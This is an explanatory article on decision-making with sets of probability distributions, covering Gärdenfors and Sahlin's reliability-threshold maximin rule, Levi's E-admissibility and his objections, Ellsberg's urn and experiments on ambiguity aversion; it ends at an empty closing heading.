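# Reliability thresholds and E-admissibility: two rules for deciding with many probability distributions

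## Why one probability distribution may not be enough

Decision theory is the study of how a person, firm or machine should choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. In its standard form, which philosophers call Bayesian, the chooser holds a single probability distribution, which assigns each way the world might be a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. The chooser then picks the option with the best average result, weighted by those numbers. A rival tradition, imprecise probability, lets the chooser work with a set of distributions when the evidence does not single one out.

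A set of distributions is harder to act on than a single one, because an option that is best under one distribution may not be best under another. In *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974, reprinted in 2016), the American philosopher Isaac Levi held that a chooser may take an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set, a condition he called E-admissibility. In 1982, the Swedish philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed instead that the chooser first discard every distribution whose support from the available information falls below a reliability threshold, and then take the option whose worst average result under the remaining distributions is highest.

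### Expected utility

An option is something the chooser can do. A state is one of the ways the world might be, described in enough detail that an option and a state together determine an outcome. Utility is a number that measures how much the chooser values an outcome, on a scale where an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth as much as 5 for sure.

Take a fruit grower who must decide at dusk whether to cover her trees. There are two states, frost and no frost. Covering costs her some labour and saves the crop, so its utility is 6 either way. Leaving the trees bare has utility 10 if the night stays mild and 0 if it freezes. To compare the options she multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of the state that leads to it, and adds up the results. In the notation of decision theory, the expected utility of an option *a* under a distribution *p* is

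$$EU_p(a)=\sum_{s} p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

where *s* runs over the states. If she puts the probability of frost at 0.3, leaving the trees bare has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, which beats 6. At 0.5 it has only 5, and she should cover them. The verdict flips at 0.4.

The states can be physical facts, like frost, or what some group of people values. Both proposals matter to designers of AI agents because an agent that acts for people seldom knows exactly what they want.

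Only probabilities and utilities enter the sum, so two decisions with the same probabilities and utilities must get the same answer. The grower should do the same thing tonight whether she took her 0.3 from forty years of records or guessed it.

### Miss Julie's three tennis matches

Gärdenfors and Sahlin thought this consequence wrong, and they invented an example to show why. Someone invites Miss Julie to bet on three tennis matches. She has followed the results of the players in match A, watched them play and heard what shape they are in, and she concludes that the match will be very even. She knows nothing about match B that bears on who will win. She has heard that one player in match C is excellent and the other is an amateur, so everybody who knows them regards the result as settled, but she doesn't know which player is which.

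Miss Julie gives the first-named player a 50% probability of winning in each of the three matches. If she is offered the same bet on each match, she maximises expected utility by taking all three bets when the terms favour her and none when they are against her. Yet it seems perfectly sensible to bet only on match A. Acting on the 50% is especially odd in match C, because Miss Julie is sure that the first player's chance of winning, given how good the two players actually are, is close to 0 or close to 1.

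A single distribution cannot represent a bettor who would rather back either player in match A than either player in match B. Her probability for each player in B would have to be below 50%, but one of them has to win, so the two probabilities must add up to 100%. A defender of the single distribution might reply that her real probability for a player in B is below 50%, whatever she says, but this works only if she objects to backing just one of the two players.

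In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg published a choice problem that psychologists could run as an experiment, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) works through it. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which fits a single distribution only if red has a higher probability than blue. Many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Yellow is in both of these bets, so this choice requires blue to have a higher probability than red. No single distribution fits both choices. Some later experiments found the pattern less common than its fame suggests, and the fact that people choose this way does not prove that they should.

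A more deflating explanation, which the encyclopedia credits to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, is that people have learned to suspect whoever offers them a bet. This fits Miss Julie's case well, since the person offering a bet on match C may well know which player is the amateur. The example avoids this problem if she can pick the player herself. But she could then pick by tossing a coin, which would give her an even chance of winning however strong the players are, and this seems to weaken the case for avoiding match B. The example therefore does not settle the matter alone, but it does show clearly that her three opinions differ in a way the shared 50% does not capture.

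Opinions like hers about match A are rare outside gambling. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson writes in *From the casino to the jungle* that playing roulette is about as close as anyone gets to deciding with known probabilities. He says life is usually more like an expedition into a jungle with unknown dangers, but the disciplines that advise decision makers commonly proceed as if they had reasonably reliable probability estimates for every outcome.

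### The weight of evidence

Miss Julie has a large body of evidence about match A and none about match B, but her 50% does not record how much evidence she has. The economist John Maynard Keynes called this amount the *weight* of the argument in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921). New evidence may raise or lower a probability, he wrote, but it always adds weight. In his metaphor, probability measures the difference between the favourable and the unfavourable evidence, and weight measures their sum. *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* (Peden 2018) gives the example of someone who hears a forecast of a calm day tomorrow, which lowers the probability of wind but increases the weight behind it. The paper also includes an older example from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in which half the beans in a sample from a bag are red. Anyone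 would trust "half the bag is red" more after drawing 1,000 beans than after drawing two.

It seemed plausible to Keynes that a decision maker should take account of weight, but he found it difficult to think of a clear example and doubted that the idea had much practical significance. He returned to it in the *General Theory*, where he writes that it is foolish to rely heavily on matters that are "very uncertain". In a footnote, he explains that he does not mean "very improbable" and refers the reader to his earlier chapter on weight. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (Runde 1990) starts from the line about uncertain matters.

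In 1958 the philosopher Karl Popper used the gap between probability and weight to object to any theory that treats probability as a matter of rational belief. *Bayesian issues in the 1950s* (Stigler 2024) reproduces the argument along with letters it provoked. Someone who has an untested penny, and no reason to favour either side, gives heads on some future toss a probability of 1/2. If she then learns that a million tosses of the penny gave 500,000 heads, within 20 either way, her probability for the future toss is still 1/2. On the usual definition, evidence is relevant to a claim when it changes the claim's probability, so the million tosses are irrelevant to the future one. Popper called this the paradox of ideal evidence and thought such theories could not solve it.

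The statistician Jimmie Savage, whose 1954 book had championed the subjective approach, wrote to Popper that he saw no paradox, because the two situations differ in the probability of two heads in a row. That probability is 1/4 for the tested penny but higher for the untested one, because a first head is some reason to think that the penny favours heads. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, it is 1/3. Stigler sides with Savage. Popper looked only at the average of the believer's opinion about the penny's bias, but that opinion is a whole distribution over possible biases. A million balanced tosses leave the average at 1/2 but narrow the distribution from the entire range to a spike. Popper's reply did not answer this point and instead complained that physics needs an objective theory of probability.

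Savage was right about what a single distribution can represent, but his answer does not justify Miss Julie's bets. A bet on one toss pays according to that toss alone, so its expected utility depends only on the believer's probability of 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same criticism of an appeal to *resiliency*, the tendency of a well-supported probability to move little when new evidence arrives. Bayesians can use resiliency to describe the difference between the pennies, but as long as they maximise expected utility, they cannot use it to justify a preference for betting on the tested one. A rule that favoured resilient probabilities would depart from orthodoxy as much as a set of distributions does.

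### Sets of distributions

With two states, every distribution is a point on a line. For the grower, the line shows the probability of frost, from 0 to 1, and the probability of no frost is the remainder. A set of distributions is some portion of the line. Miss Julie's opinion about match A is the single point 0.5. For match B it could be the entire line. For match C it might be two short stretches at the ends, say from 0 to 0.05 and from 0.95 to 1. The encyclopedia suggests picturing such a set as a committee whose members each have a complete and exact opinion, and which as a whole represents one person's beliefs.

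Many writers require the set to be convex. A set is convex if, for any *p* and *q* in it and any number α between 0 and 1, it also contains the weighted average α*p* + (1 − α)*q*. On a line, a convex set is an unbroken stretch. Miss Julie's sets for A and B are convex, but her set for C is not, since averaging 0.02 and 0.98 gives 0.5, which lies in the gap. A "convex Bayesian", in the terms of *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*, adds all the missing averages to such a set. For match C, the set then covers the whole line, so her opinion about C becomes indistinguishable from her opinion about B.

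Averaging two distributions can also lose a judgment of independence that they share. Suppose both treat two events as independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Their equal-weight average gives each event a probability of 1/2 and gives both occurring together 5/18, whereas independence would require 1/4. Levi still argued that a set of distributions should be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members.

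He also insisted that a believer can hold a set of distributions without having an exact opinion that introspection has failed to find. He writes, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, that declining to name a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one. Levi's reading is needed to explain Miss Julie's choices. If she had an exact opinion about match B but could not identify it, her choices should still fit some single distribution, but no single distribution fits her reluctance to back either player.

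Peden defends a measure of weight, taken from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, that equals 1 minus the length of the interval of probabilities. If an urn holds 100 tickets and 10 are blue, the probability of drawing a blue ticket is exactly 0.1, so the weight is 1. If we then learn that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where the share of blue tickets is somewhere between 0.2 and 1, the interval is 0.8 long and the weight drops to 0.2. Relevant information has reduced the weight. Keynes had ruled this out, but Peden thinks he was wrong. The measure has trouble with conflicting evidence, though. In the encyclopedia's example, two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, so the interval is wide even though there is plenty of evidence. A set of distributions alone also doesn't rank them by how well the evidence supports each one.

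### Two separate tasks

Someone who gives up the single distribution must first decide which distributions to use, and then how to choose between options with them. Gärdenfors and Sahlin use a reliability threshold for the first step and a comparison of worst cases for the second. Levi's E-admissibility is a rule for the second step.

The grower's example shows why it helps to keep the tasks apart. Suppose she admits every probability of frost from 0.2 to 0.6. Leaving the trees bare then has an expected utility between 4 and 8, depending on the probability, while covering them always has an expected utility of 6. Which option is better depends on which admitted distribution she uses, so she needs a further rule to choose. But suppose she finds good reason to rule out probabilities above 0.35. Leaving the trees bare then has an expected utility of at least 6.5 under every remaining distribution,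 so she can choose it without a further rule.

If she avoids the first task by admitting every distribution, she will be unable to learn, a problem called belief inertia. Suppose a piece of evidence is ten times as likely if some hypothesis is true as if it is false. The evidence raises a starting probability of 0.5 to about 0.91, and one of 0.01 to about 0.09. But if the starting set runs all the way from 0 to 1, the updated set does too, because every final probability can be reached from some starting probability. Removing 0 and 1 themselves does not help, because the remaining probabilities still fill the whole range between them after the update. To learn anything about the hypothesis by updating each distribution in this way, she has to leave out more than the end points, and she needs a reason for choosing which distributions to leave out.

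## Rank the distributions, drop the unreliable ones, compare worst cases

The procedure of dropping unreliable distributions and comparing worst cases comes from *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (Gärdenfors and Sahlin, 1988), a reprint of the 1982 paper that introduced the Miss Julie example.

### The steps in order

The decision maker first lists every distribution that is epistemically possible for her, meaning that nothing she knows rules it out. Each one might give the true chances, which are facts about the set-up rather than her opinion. For match B, one of these distributions gives the first-named player a 25% chance of winning. The philosopher Paul Weirich explains in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules* that Gärdenfors and Sahlin treat chances as relative to the information someone could practically obtain. So a past event can have a chance strictly between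 0 and 1 if nobody could practically find out whether it happened.

She then ranks the candidates by reliability, written ρ. A candidate that rests on careful statistical testing ranks high, and one that rests on guesswork ranks low. Gärdenfors and Sahlin don't define reliability precisely, but on Weirich's reading they encourage us to think of it as how likely a distribution is to be the correct one. (Levi attacked the whole idea that distributions differ in reliability.)

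Next she picks a threshold, ρ0, and drops every candidate whose reliability falls below it. The rest form her admitted set. How high she sets the threshold depends on how willing she is to risk dropping the correct distribution.

The rest is arithmetic. For each option she computes the expected utility under every admitted distribution and notes the lowest figure. She takes the option whose lowest figure is highest. If *P* is the full list of candidates, she chooses the option *a* that maximises

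$$\min_{p\in P,\;\rho(p)\ge\rho_0} EU_p(a)$$

Gärdenfors had introduced this last step, the maximin expected utility rule, in a paper of 1979.

### Miss Julie's bet

Suppose Miss Julie can make a bet that wins her 30 if the first-named player wins and loses her 20 if that player loses. Assume her utility is proportional to money, so refusing the bet is worth 0. If the player's chance of winning is *p*, the bet's expected utility is 30*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 50*p* − 20.

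She knows so much about match A that only one candidate probability, 0.5, reaches her threshold. The bet is worth 5, so she takes it. For match B, her information supports 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 about equally well, and all three reach the threshold. The bet is worth −7.5, 5 and 17.5 respectively. The lowest value is below 0, so she declines. If she had averaged the three values, she would have got 5 again and treated the two matches alike.

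The break-even point is 0.4, where 50*p* − 20 equals 0. She takes the bet only if the lowest admitted probability is at least 0.4. Higher ones make no difference, so she would still decline the bet on match B if she learned that the player might even have a 90% chance of winning. For a gain of *g* and a loss of *l*, the break-even point is *l*/(*g* + *l*). If she could gain 30 and lose only 5, it would drop to about 0.14, and she would bet on match B too.

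The second player's admitted probabilities in match B are also 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so a bet on that player with the same terms has the same lowest value, −7.5. Miss Julie will therefore back either player in match A and neither player in match B, a pattern that no single distribution allows.

In match C, where the first player's chance is either close to 0 or close to 1, the lowest expected utility is −20, or just above it if she rules out a chance of exactly 0, so the rule is even less favourable to match C than to match B. Filling the gap between the two stretches to make her set convex makes no difference here. An option's expected utility under a weighted average of two distributions always lies between its expected utilities under the two, so adding averages never lowers the minimum.

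### Full information and no information

When the decision maker knows the chances, she admits only one distribution. Each option then has a single expected utility, and she maximizes it as a strict Bayesian would. When she knows nothing relevant, no distribution has better backing than any other, so she admits them all. For each option, one of these distributions puts all its probability on the state in which that option turns out worst, so the option's lowest expected utility is the utility of its worst outcome. She therefore chooses the option with the best worst outcome, as recommended by maximin, an old rule for choosing in complete ignorance. Weirich considers the procedure's smooth movement between these extremes a point in its favour.

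Plain maximin can give different answers depending on how finely someone divides the states, and the general rule has the same defect. Gärdenfors and Sahlin write that their recommendations stay the same when the division gets coarser, but Weirich says this is not always true.

A variation on the fruit grower shows how it can fail. Suppose covering the trees is worth only 3 this time, and she knows nothing about tonight's sky. She lists two states: "cloudy", when bare trees are worth 10, and "clear". Clear nights bring frost 60% of the time, so she calculates the utility of bare trees on a clear night as 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The worst outcome of leaving the trees bare is then 4, which is more than 3, so she leaves them bare. If she had listed "clear with frost" as a separate state, the worst outcome would have been 0 and she would have covered them.

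Weirich repairs the procedure by requiring states that lead to *basic* outcomes, whose utilities stay the same if the states are subdivided further. He thinks that Gärdenfors and Sahlin assumed this without saying so. The repair matters because a utility of 4 that already incorporates a probability hides part of the uncertainty that the procedure should examine.

### The risk of dropping the correct distribution

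Weirich separates two kinds of risk in the procedure. Pragmatic risk is the risk of a bad outcome, such as losing 20. Epistemic risk is the risk of leaving the correct distribution out of the admitted set. The decision maker chooses how much epistemic risk to take by setting the threshold, but she can't choose her level of pragmatic risk, because under the maximin step she always judges an option by its lowest expected utility.

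Epistemic risk has a simple measure:

$$R = 1-\frac{\rho(\text{admitted})}{\rho(\text{all possible})}$$

Here the ρ of a set is the sum of its members' reliabilities. *R* is 0 if she keeps every candidate and rises towards 1 as she drops more of the total reliability. To calculate *R*, she needs reliabilities that are numbers on a common scale, not just a ranking, because she has to add them. Probabilities of probabilities meet this requirement, and if she uses them, *R* is the probability that the correct distribution is among those she dropped. Sahlin (1983), in *On second order probabilities and the notion of epistemic risk*, argued that such probabilities can usefully extend Bayesian theory.

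Suppose Miss Julie hears a little about match B and considers four possible values for the first player's chance of winning: 0.3 (reliability 0.1), 0.45 (reliability 0.3), 0.5 (reliability 0.4) and 0.7 (reliability 0.2). The reliabilities add up to 1. Whether she takes the same bet, which wins 30 or loses 20, now depends on the reliability threshold.

| Threshold ρ0 | Admitted chances | R | Lowest expected utility | Decision |
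|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3, 0.45, 0.5, 0.7 | 0 | −5 | Decline |
| 0.2 | 0.45, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.5 | Accept |
| 0.3 | 0.45, 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 | Accept |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | Accept |

A more cautious person sets a lower threshold. She ignores every distribution below the threshold, so raising it increases the risk that she ignores the correct one. With ρ0 at 0.1, Miss Julie takes seriously even the poorly supported possibility that the player has a 30% chance, so she refuses the bet. With ρ0 at 0.2, she accepts a 10% risk that she has dropped the correct distribution, and she bets.

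Lowering the threshold can only add distributions, so it can lower an option's minimum but never raise it. A lower threshold therefore favours options whose value is the same under every distribution, like refusing the bet, because their minimum can't fall. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 triples *R* but leaves the value of the bet unchanged, because the chance that drops out is the most favourable one. At 0.4 only one distribution is left, so she is a strict Bayesian with a probability of 0.5, and *R* is 0.6. The procedure allows this, but Gärdenfors and Sahlin thought that keeping only one distribution usually means taking an extreme epistemic risk.

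### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. If the prize has a utility of 90, the expected utility of a bet for a given mix equals the number of winning marbles in the urn.

Someone who admits every mix and compares worst cases makes the two choices that no single distribution fits. A bet on red is worth 30 whatever the mix, but a bet on blue is worth 0 if there are no blue marbles, so she prefers red. A bet on "blue or yellow" is always worth 60, but a bet on "red or yellow" is worth only 30 if there are no yellow marbles, so she prefers "blue or yellow".

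She can drop many of the mixes without changing either choice. If she admits only urns with between 20 and 40 blue marbles, blue has a minimum of 20 and red has 30, while "red or yellow" has a minimum of 50 and "blue or yellow" has 60. If she admits only the even mix, she is indifferent in both choices and the pattern disappears.

The rule produces the pattern because it assesses the two uncertain bets under different distributions. It assesses the bet on blue under the distribution that makes blue least likely, and the bet on "red or yellow" under the one that makes yellow least likely. She therefore judges each bet by its worst case, though she never believes that both colours are scarce.

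Weirich thinks that expected utility can explain the same choices if we describe the outcomes fully. Someone who bets on blue runs the risk of relying on a poorly supported probability, whether or not she wins the money. If she dislikes that risk, every outcome of the bet is worth a little less to her, so she can follow the standard rule and still prefer red when both colors have a probability of 1/3. But the size of this discount is a free choice, so the theory rules out very little until someone explains how to measure the discount independently. A threshold is also adjustable, but when the range of possible mixes is known, it limits how much a person should pay to avoid the uncertainty.

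Some experiments let us estimate roughly where people set the reliability threshold. Camerer and Weber (1992), in *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences*, review a test by MacCrimmon and Larsson in which 15 of 19 subjects made Ellsberg's pair of choices. When the experimenters lowered the known probability of red from 1/3 to 1/4, only six did. Anyone who counted as reliable a mix in which fewer than a third of the unknown balls were blue should still have preferred red. So if these subjects followed the rule, at least nine of the 15 had dropped all such mixes.

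### Experiments with bets and urns

In 1964, Becker and Brownson tested how much people would pay to avoid an urn with unknown contents. They screened their subjects with a two-colour version of Ellsberg's problem and kept the roughly half who avoided ambiguity, the usual term in psychology and economics for uncertainty about a probability. These subjects then chose one urn from each of ten pairs that differed in the possible range of red balls, and the experimenters played one of the choices for $1. According to Camerer and Weber, the subjects picked the less ambiguous urn every time. They gave up an average of 72% of the bet's expected value to bet on an urn with exactly 50 red balls instead of one with anywhere from 0 to 100, and 28% when the other urn had from 40 to 60.

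The first figure fits the maximin rule well. The known urn was worth 50 cents, and the subjects paid 36 cents to avoid the wide-open urn, so they in effect valued it at 14 cents. Someone who ignored every urn with fewer than 14 red balls would have done the same. The second figure does not fit. The subjects paid 14 cents to avoid an urn with at least 40 red balls, which is worth at least 40 cents under every possible distribution. Someone who follows the rule and values such small sums at face value should pay at most 10 cents. No threshold can explain the extra 4 cents, because even the lowest one, which admits the worst urn, gives a worst case of 40 cents. The averages also come only from people whom the screening had selected for their dislike of ambiguity.

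Robert Goldsmith and Sahlin used everyday events instead of urns, including a bus strike in Verona in the coming week. *The role of second-order probabilities in decision making* (Sahlin and Goldsmith, 1983) summarises two studies in which people ranked bets of three basic types. The subjects themselves assessed the probability of each event and the associated second-order probabilities. Most of them fitted one of two models of how people use second-order probabilities.

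Camerer and Weber give more detail about the choices in another report on this work. Among bets with equal first-order probability, about half of the subjects preferred the less ambiguous event when they could win and the more ambiguous one when they could lose. Some subjects changed their preference with the probability. For gains, they usually preferred ambiguity at low probabilities and avoided it at high ones, and for losses they did the reverse.

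In *Decision making with unreliable probabilities*, Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1983) assess their theory against evidence of this sort and compare it with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose. A preference for ambiguity is the hardest finding to reconcile with their rule. If one bet loses 10 with a well-supported probability of 0.5, and another loses 10 with a probability somewhere from 0.25 to 0.75, their lowest expected utilities are −5 and −7.5, so the rule always favours the reliable one. It also favours the reliable bet when there is a small chance of a gain. For a prize worth 100, a known probability of 0.1 gives an expected utility of 10, while a range from 0.05 to 0.15 gives a minimum of 5.

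Perhaps the subjects did not centre the range where the experimenters thought they did. Heath and Tversky told people that a probability was "around .01" and asked whether it was above, below or exactly that. Three quarters said above. Nearly 60% said that an ambiguous 0.9 was most likely below 0.9. Someone who follows the maximin rule will take the ambiguous bet if every probability she admits is above the known one. This could account for the preference for ambiguity at low probabilities of winning, but it does little to explain choices about losses at middling probabilities. Cohen, Jaffray and Said compared a 50% chance with an unknown one, for stakes of 10 francs. They found that 59% of subjects avoided ambiguity when they could win, but when they could lose, only 25% avoided it and a third preferred it.

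In *Modeling Ellsberg's Paradox in Vague-Vague Cases*, Kramer and Budescu (1999) gave 107 students 63 pairs of urns whose ranges had the same midpoint but different widths. They offered each pair twice, once with a prize for red and once with a prize for blue. The students chose the more precise urn about 51% of the time, chose the vaguer one 27% of the time, and had no preference the rest of the time. The maximin rule can explain choosing the more precise urn, and with a high threshold it can explain indifference. It can explain choosing the vaguer urn only if the students read the ranges as lopsided.

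Reliability may also be the wrong thing to measure. Heath and Tversky found that people who knew a lot about football would rather bet on football than on a chance device with the same probability. The chance device's probability is about as reliable as any, so its lowest expected utility should be at least as high as the football bet's. Heath and Tversky think people like to bet where they feel competent. Yates and Zukowski offered an urn with five red and five blue chips, a second in which every number of red chips from 0 to 10 was equally likely, and a third with an unknown mix. People paid about 20% of expected value to bet on the first urn rather than the second, and they liked the third least. If the second urn counts as a known 50%, the rule values it the same as the first and cannot explain the payment. If it counts as eleven equally reliable distributions, its lowest expected utility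 is 0, so the rule cannot rank the third urn below it.

Suspicion of the experimenter may still explain much of this. Subjects in a typical Ellsberg experiment know that somebody else knows what is in the urn. When Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, removed that difference in information but left the ambiguity, the subjects preferred the ambiguous bet. But Curley, Yates and Abrams found that people avoided ambiguity even when they said the urn could not be biased against them, though they may have done so out of habit. *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions* reports experiments in which people chose which event to bet on, and a large majority were neutral towards ambiguity.

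The rule therefore describes how some people choose in some bets, but the experiments are less useful for judging whether it is good advice. Slovic and Tversky showed 49 students written arguments for and against Ellsberg's pattern before they chose, and 80% chose it anyway. This suggests that the pattern is not just a careless mistake, but Camerer and Weber note that the argument against it may have been a poor one.

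### Earlier rules and later axioms

Comparing worst expected results over a set of distributions had been proposed before 1982. In 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald recommended that statisticians choose the procedure with the smallest maximum expected loss across the distributions they consider possible. In 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested that someone with partial knowledge could make the same comparison over a narrower class of distributions. Neither gave a method for deciding which distributions to include.

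Hurwicz's name is also attached to a rule that mixes the worst case with the best. Its expected-utility form gives weight α to an option's lowest expected utility and 1 − α to its highest. For Miss Julie's original bet on match B, the result is −7.5α + 17.5(1 − α), which is positive whenever α is below 0.7. She could then bet on match B without dropping any distribution, because she is fairly optimistic. Gärdenfors and Sahlin fix α at 1, so only the lowest expected utility counts. The example illustrates Weirich's point about pragmatic risk.

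In 1952 the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann considered someone who has a best guess at the distribution but does not fully trust it. One form of their proposal gives weight *k* to an option's expected utility under the best guess and 1 − *k* to its worst outcome. If Miss Julie's best guess is 0.5 and *k* is one half, the bet on match B is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−20) = −7.5. This matches the earlier figure because the formula is equivalent to maximin expected utility over a set of distributions, here those formed by mixing the best guess half and half with every possible distribution. These mixtures give all the probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75, and the lowest expected utility over those is −7.5. The set depends on a single number, *k*, which Hodges and Lehmann leave the decision maker to choose. Gärdenfors and Sahlin add to this tradition by tying the restriction to how well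 the evidence supports each distribution, but they only go part of the way because they do not define ρ exactly.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the maximin step a different kind of foundation by deriving it from axioms about preference. Several are standard. The decision maker can rank all options consistently, small changes in the options do not abruptly change her ranking, she never prefers an option that is worse in every state, and she prefers at least one option to another. The derivation depends mainly on two other axioms.

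A mixture of two options uses a random device with known chances to settle which one she gets. *Certainty independence* requires that if she prefers one option to another, she still prefers it when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome. Expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any third option, sure or not. *Uncertainty aversion* requires that if she is indifferent between two options, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

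Match B shows why Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the standard demand. At the original terms, a bet on either player has a lowest expected utility of −7.5, so Miss Julie is indifferent between the two bets. Now let a fair coin decide which player she backs. Her chance of winning is 50% whoever is stronger, so this mixture of the two bets has an expected utility of 5 under every admitted distribution. Mixing the bet on the second player with itself changes nothing, so its lowest expected utility is still −7.5. Although she was indifferent between the two bets, she is no longer indifferent once each is mixed with the bet on the second player. This violates expected utility theory but is consistent with uncertainty aversion. She should therefore accept a bet on match B after all if she can commit to the coin's result before tossing it.

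Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if she had a utility function and a convex set of distributions and took the option with the highest minimum expected utility over that set. Her preferences determine this set uniquely, but we cannot infer from them how she arrived at it. A well-informed person who drops almost no distributions and a badly informed person who drops many can end up with the same set. They then make all the same choices, although the second takes a much greater epistemic risk.

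## What could make one distribution more reliable than another

One person can take a greater epistemic risk than another only if there is a correct distribution, which either of them might have dropped. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's procedure relied on the idea of a correct distribution. Levi's *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice* (1982), published in the same journal issue, argued that this idea makes no sense for the probabilities people use to compute expected utilities.

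Levi agreed that there is something "deeply dogmatic" about requiring every rational person to have a single probability distribution. His complaint was about what it means to be undecided between several.

### An average that is not on the list

Levi calls the numbers that an agent uses to compute expected utilities her credal probabilities. Suppose Miss Julie is undecided between a credal probability of 0.9 and one of 0.1 that the first player will win match C. Gärdenfors and Sahlin treat the question of which number is correct as having an answer. One number may be more likely to be correct than the other, and if she drops one, she may drop the correct one. Levi thinks credal probabilities are neither correct nor incorrect. On his view, Miss Julie permits herself to calculate with both numbers, and she risks no error if she later stops using one.

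He argues for this by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction. Suppose Miss Julie is sure that exactly one of the two numbers is right. She should then have some degree of confidence in each, as she would with any pair of rival hypotheses. Let *x* be her credal probability that 0.9 is right, which leaves 1 − *x* for 0.1. If she became certain that 0.9 was right, she would give the first player a probability of 0.9, and the same goes for 0.1. The rules of probability then fix her probability of a win:

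$$P(\text{win})=0.9x+0.1(1-x)$$

At *x* = 0.5 this is 0.5, and at *x* = 0.8 it is 0.74. She should use this number to compute expected utilities, so it is her credal probability. But she was sure that the right credal probability was 0.9 or 0.1, and the formula gives one of those only if *x* is 1 or 0. In that case she is certain which number is right, so she was never undecided.

A longer list does not solve the problem. If she considers every number from 0 to 1 and spreads her confidence evenly, the average is 0.5, which this time is on her list. But she may now use only 0.5, so she is no longer undecided between it and the other numbers. Levi presents his argument as an elaboration of one that Savage published in 1954 and credited to Max Woodbury. It challenges the view that second-order probabilities, meaning probabilities of probabilities, do not reduce to ordinary probabilities.

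She might try to avoid the contradiction by being undecided about *x* as well. Suppose she is equally confident that *x* is 0.2 and that it is 0.8. Her probability of a win is then either 0.26 or 0.74, but these average to 0.5, so the same contradiction arises one level higher. She can be undecided at the third and fourth levels too, but according to Levi, she can postpone the contradiction forever only by leaving every possible distribution open at every higher level. Some of the second-order distributions then make 0.9 more likely to be right and others make 0.1 more likely, so she cannot say which is more reliable, as Gärdenfors and Sahlin require before she can apply a threshold.

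In *Weight of Evidence*, the Swedish philosopher Sören Halldén stops the series by allowing doubts about a probability but not doubts about those doubts, because he thinks people are free to decide how far to take their doubting. He quotes Sahlin's similar view that "very little would be gained" by going beyond the second order. That is sensible advice for anyone who has to make a decision, but it does not answer Levi, because the contradiction Levi derives already appears at the second order, as soon as *x* has a value.

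### Subjective distributions

According to Levi's *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985), Gärdenfors and Sahlin answered in *Reply to Levi* (1982) that their sets contain subjective distributions. Levi thought this made matters worse. He distinguishes two ways to understand a set of distributions. In his own view, the agent is free to calculate with any of them. In the other, her mind is a "black box" containing one exact distribution that she cannot make out, and the set lists what it might be. Levi reads the reply in this second way.

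If he is right, Gärdenfors and Sahlin can no longer defend the usual choices about Ellsberg's urn. Someone with one hidden distribution should use the same estimate of it for both choices, and no single distribution is consistent with both.

Levi's reading of the reply seems too narrow. A subjective distribution could be reliable because the evidence supports it well, whether or not it describes anything hidden in someone's mind. Miss Julie would then have no probability *x* that 0.9 is right, and Levi's derivation couldn't start. But Gärdenfors and Sahlin explain the threshold by the risk of dropping the correct distribution. If no subjective distribution is correct, they need another account of what goes wrong when a person sets her threshold too high. Despite Levi's criticism, they still used a measure of epistemic reliability in their 1983 paper.

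### Chance and credal probability

Levi also describes a way to keep the ranking, which is to rank hypotheses about chance instead. Chance is a feature of a set-up, which for a tennis match consists of the two players, the court and the conditions of play. A fair coin is fair even if no one ever tosses it, and the first player's chance of winning does not depend on what Miss Julie thinks. Hypotheses about chance are true or false, so Miss Julie can find some more probable than others, and she risks an error when she rejects one.

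Miss Julie can be sure that the chance of a win is either 0.9 or 0.1, find the two equally probable, and use their average, 0.5, as her credal probability. The average is now harmless because she knows that 0.5 isn't the chance, just as someone who expects an average of 3.5 from a die knows that no face has 3.5 spots.

Chance and credal probability can differ even when she knows the chance. Suppose she knows that the players in match A are evenly matched and that the organisers have cancelled the match. The chance of the first player winning such a match is still 0.5, but her credal probability that the player will win this one is 0. If the match goes ahead in Lund, she must assume that playing there makes no difference to the chance before she can adopt 0.5 as her credal probability. Levi calls the step from known chances to credal probabilities *direct inference*.

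Hansson (2009), in *Measuring Uncertainty*, adopts the same two levels and points out that they block the infinite series. Chances and opinions about chances are different kinds of thing, so moving from the first to the second gives us no reason to go on to opinions about opinions. Hansson also mentions an alternative that may suit people who doubt that the outcome of a single tennis match has a chance at all. In this version, the lower level contains the probabilities we would assign if we had certain further information.

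Weirich takes a distribution's reliability in the 1982 procedure to be its likelihood of being the correct objective distribution, which already amounts to this repair. This reading removes the contradiction, but it is hard to reconcile with the reply that the distributions are subjective, and it raises a new objection.

### Why not use the average?

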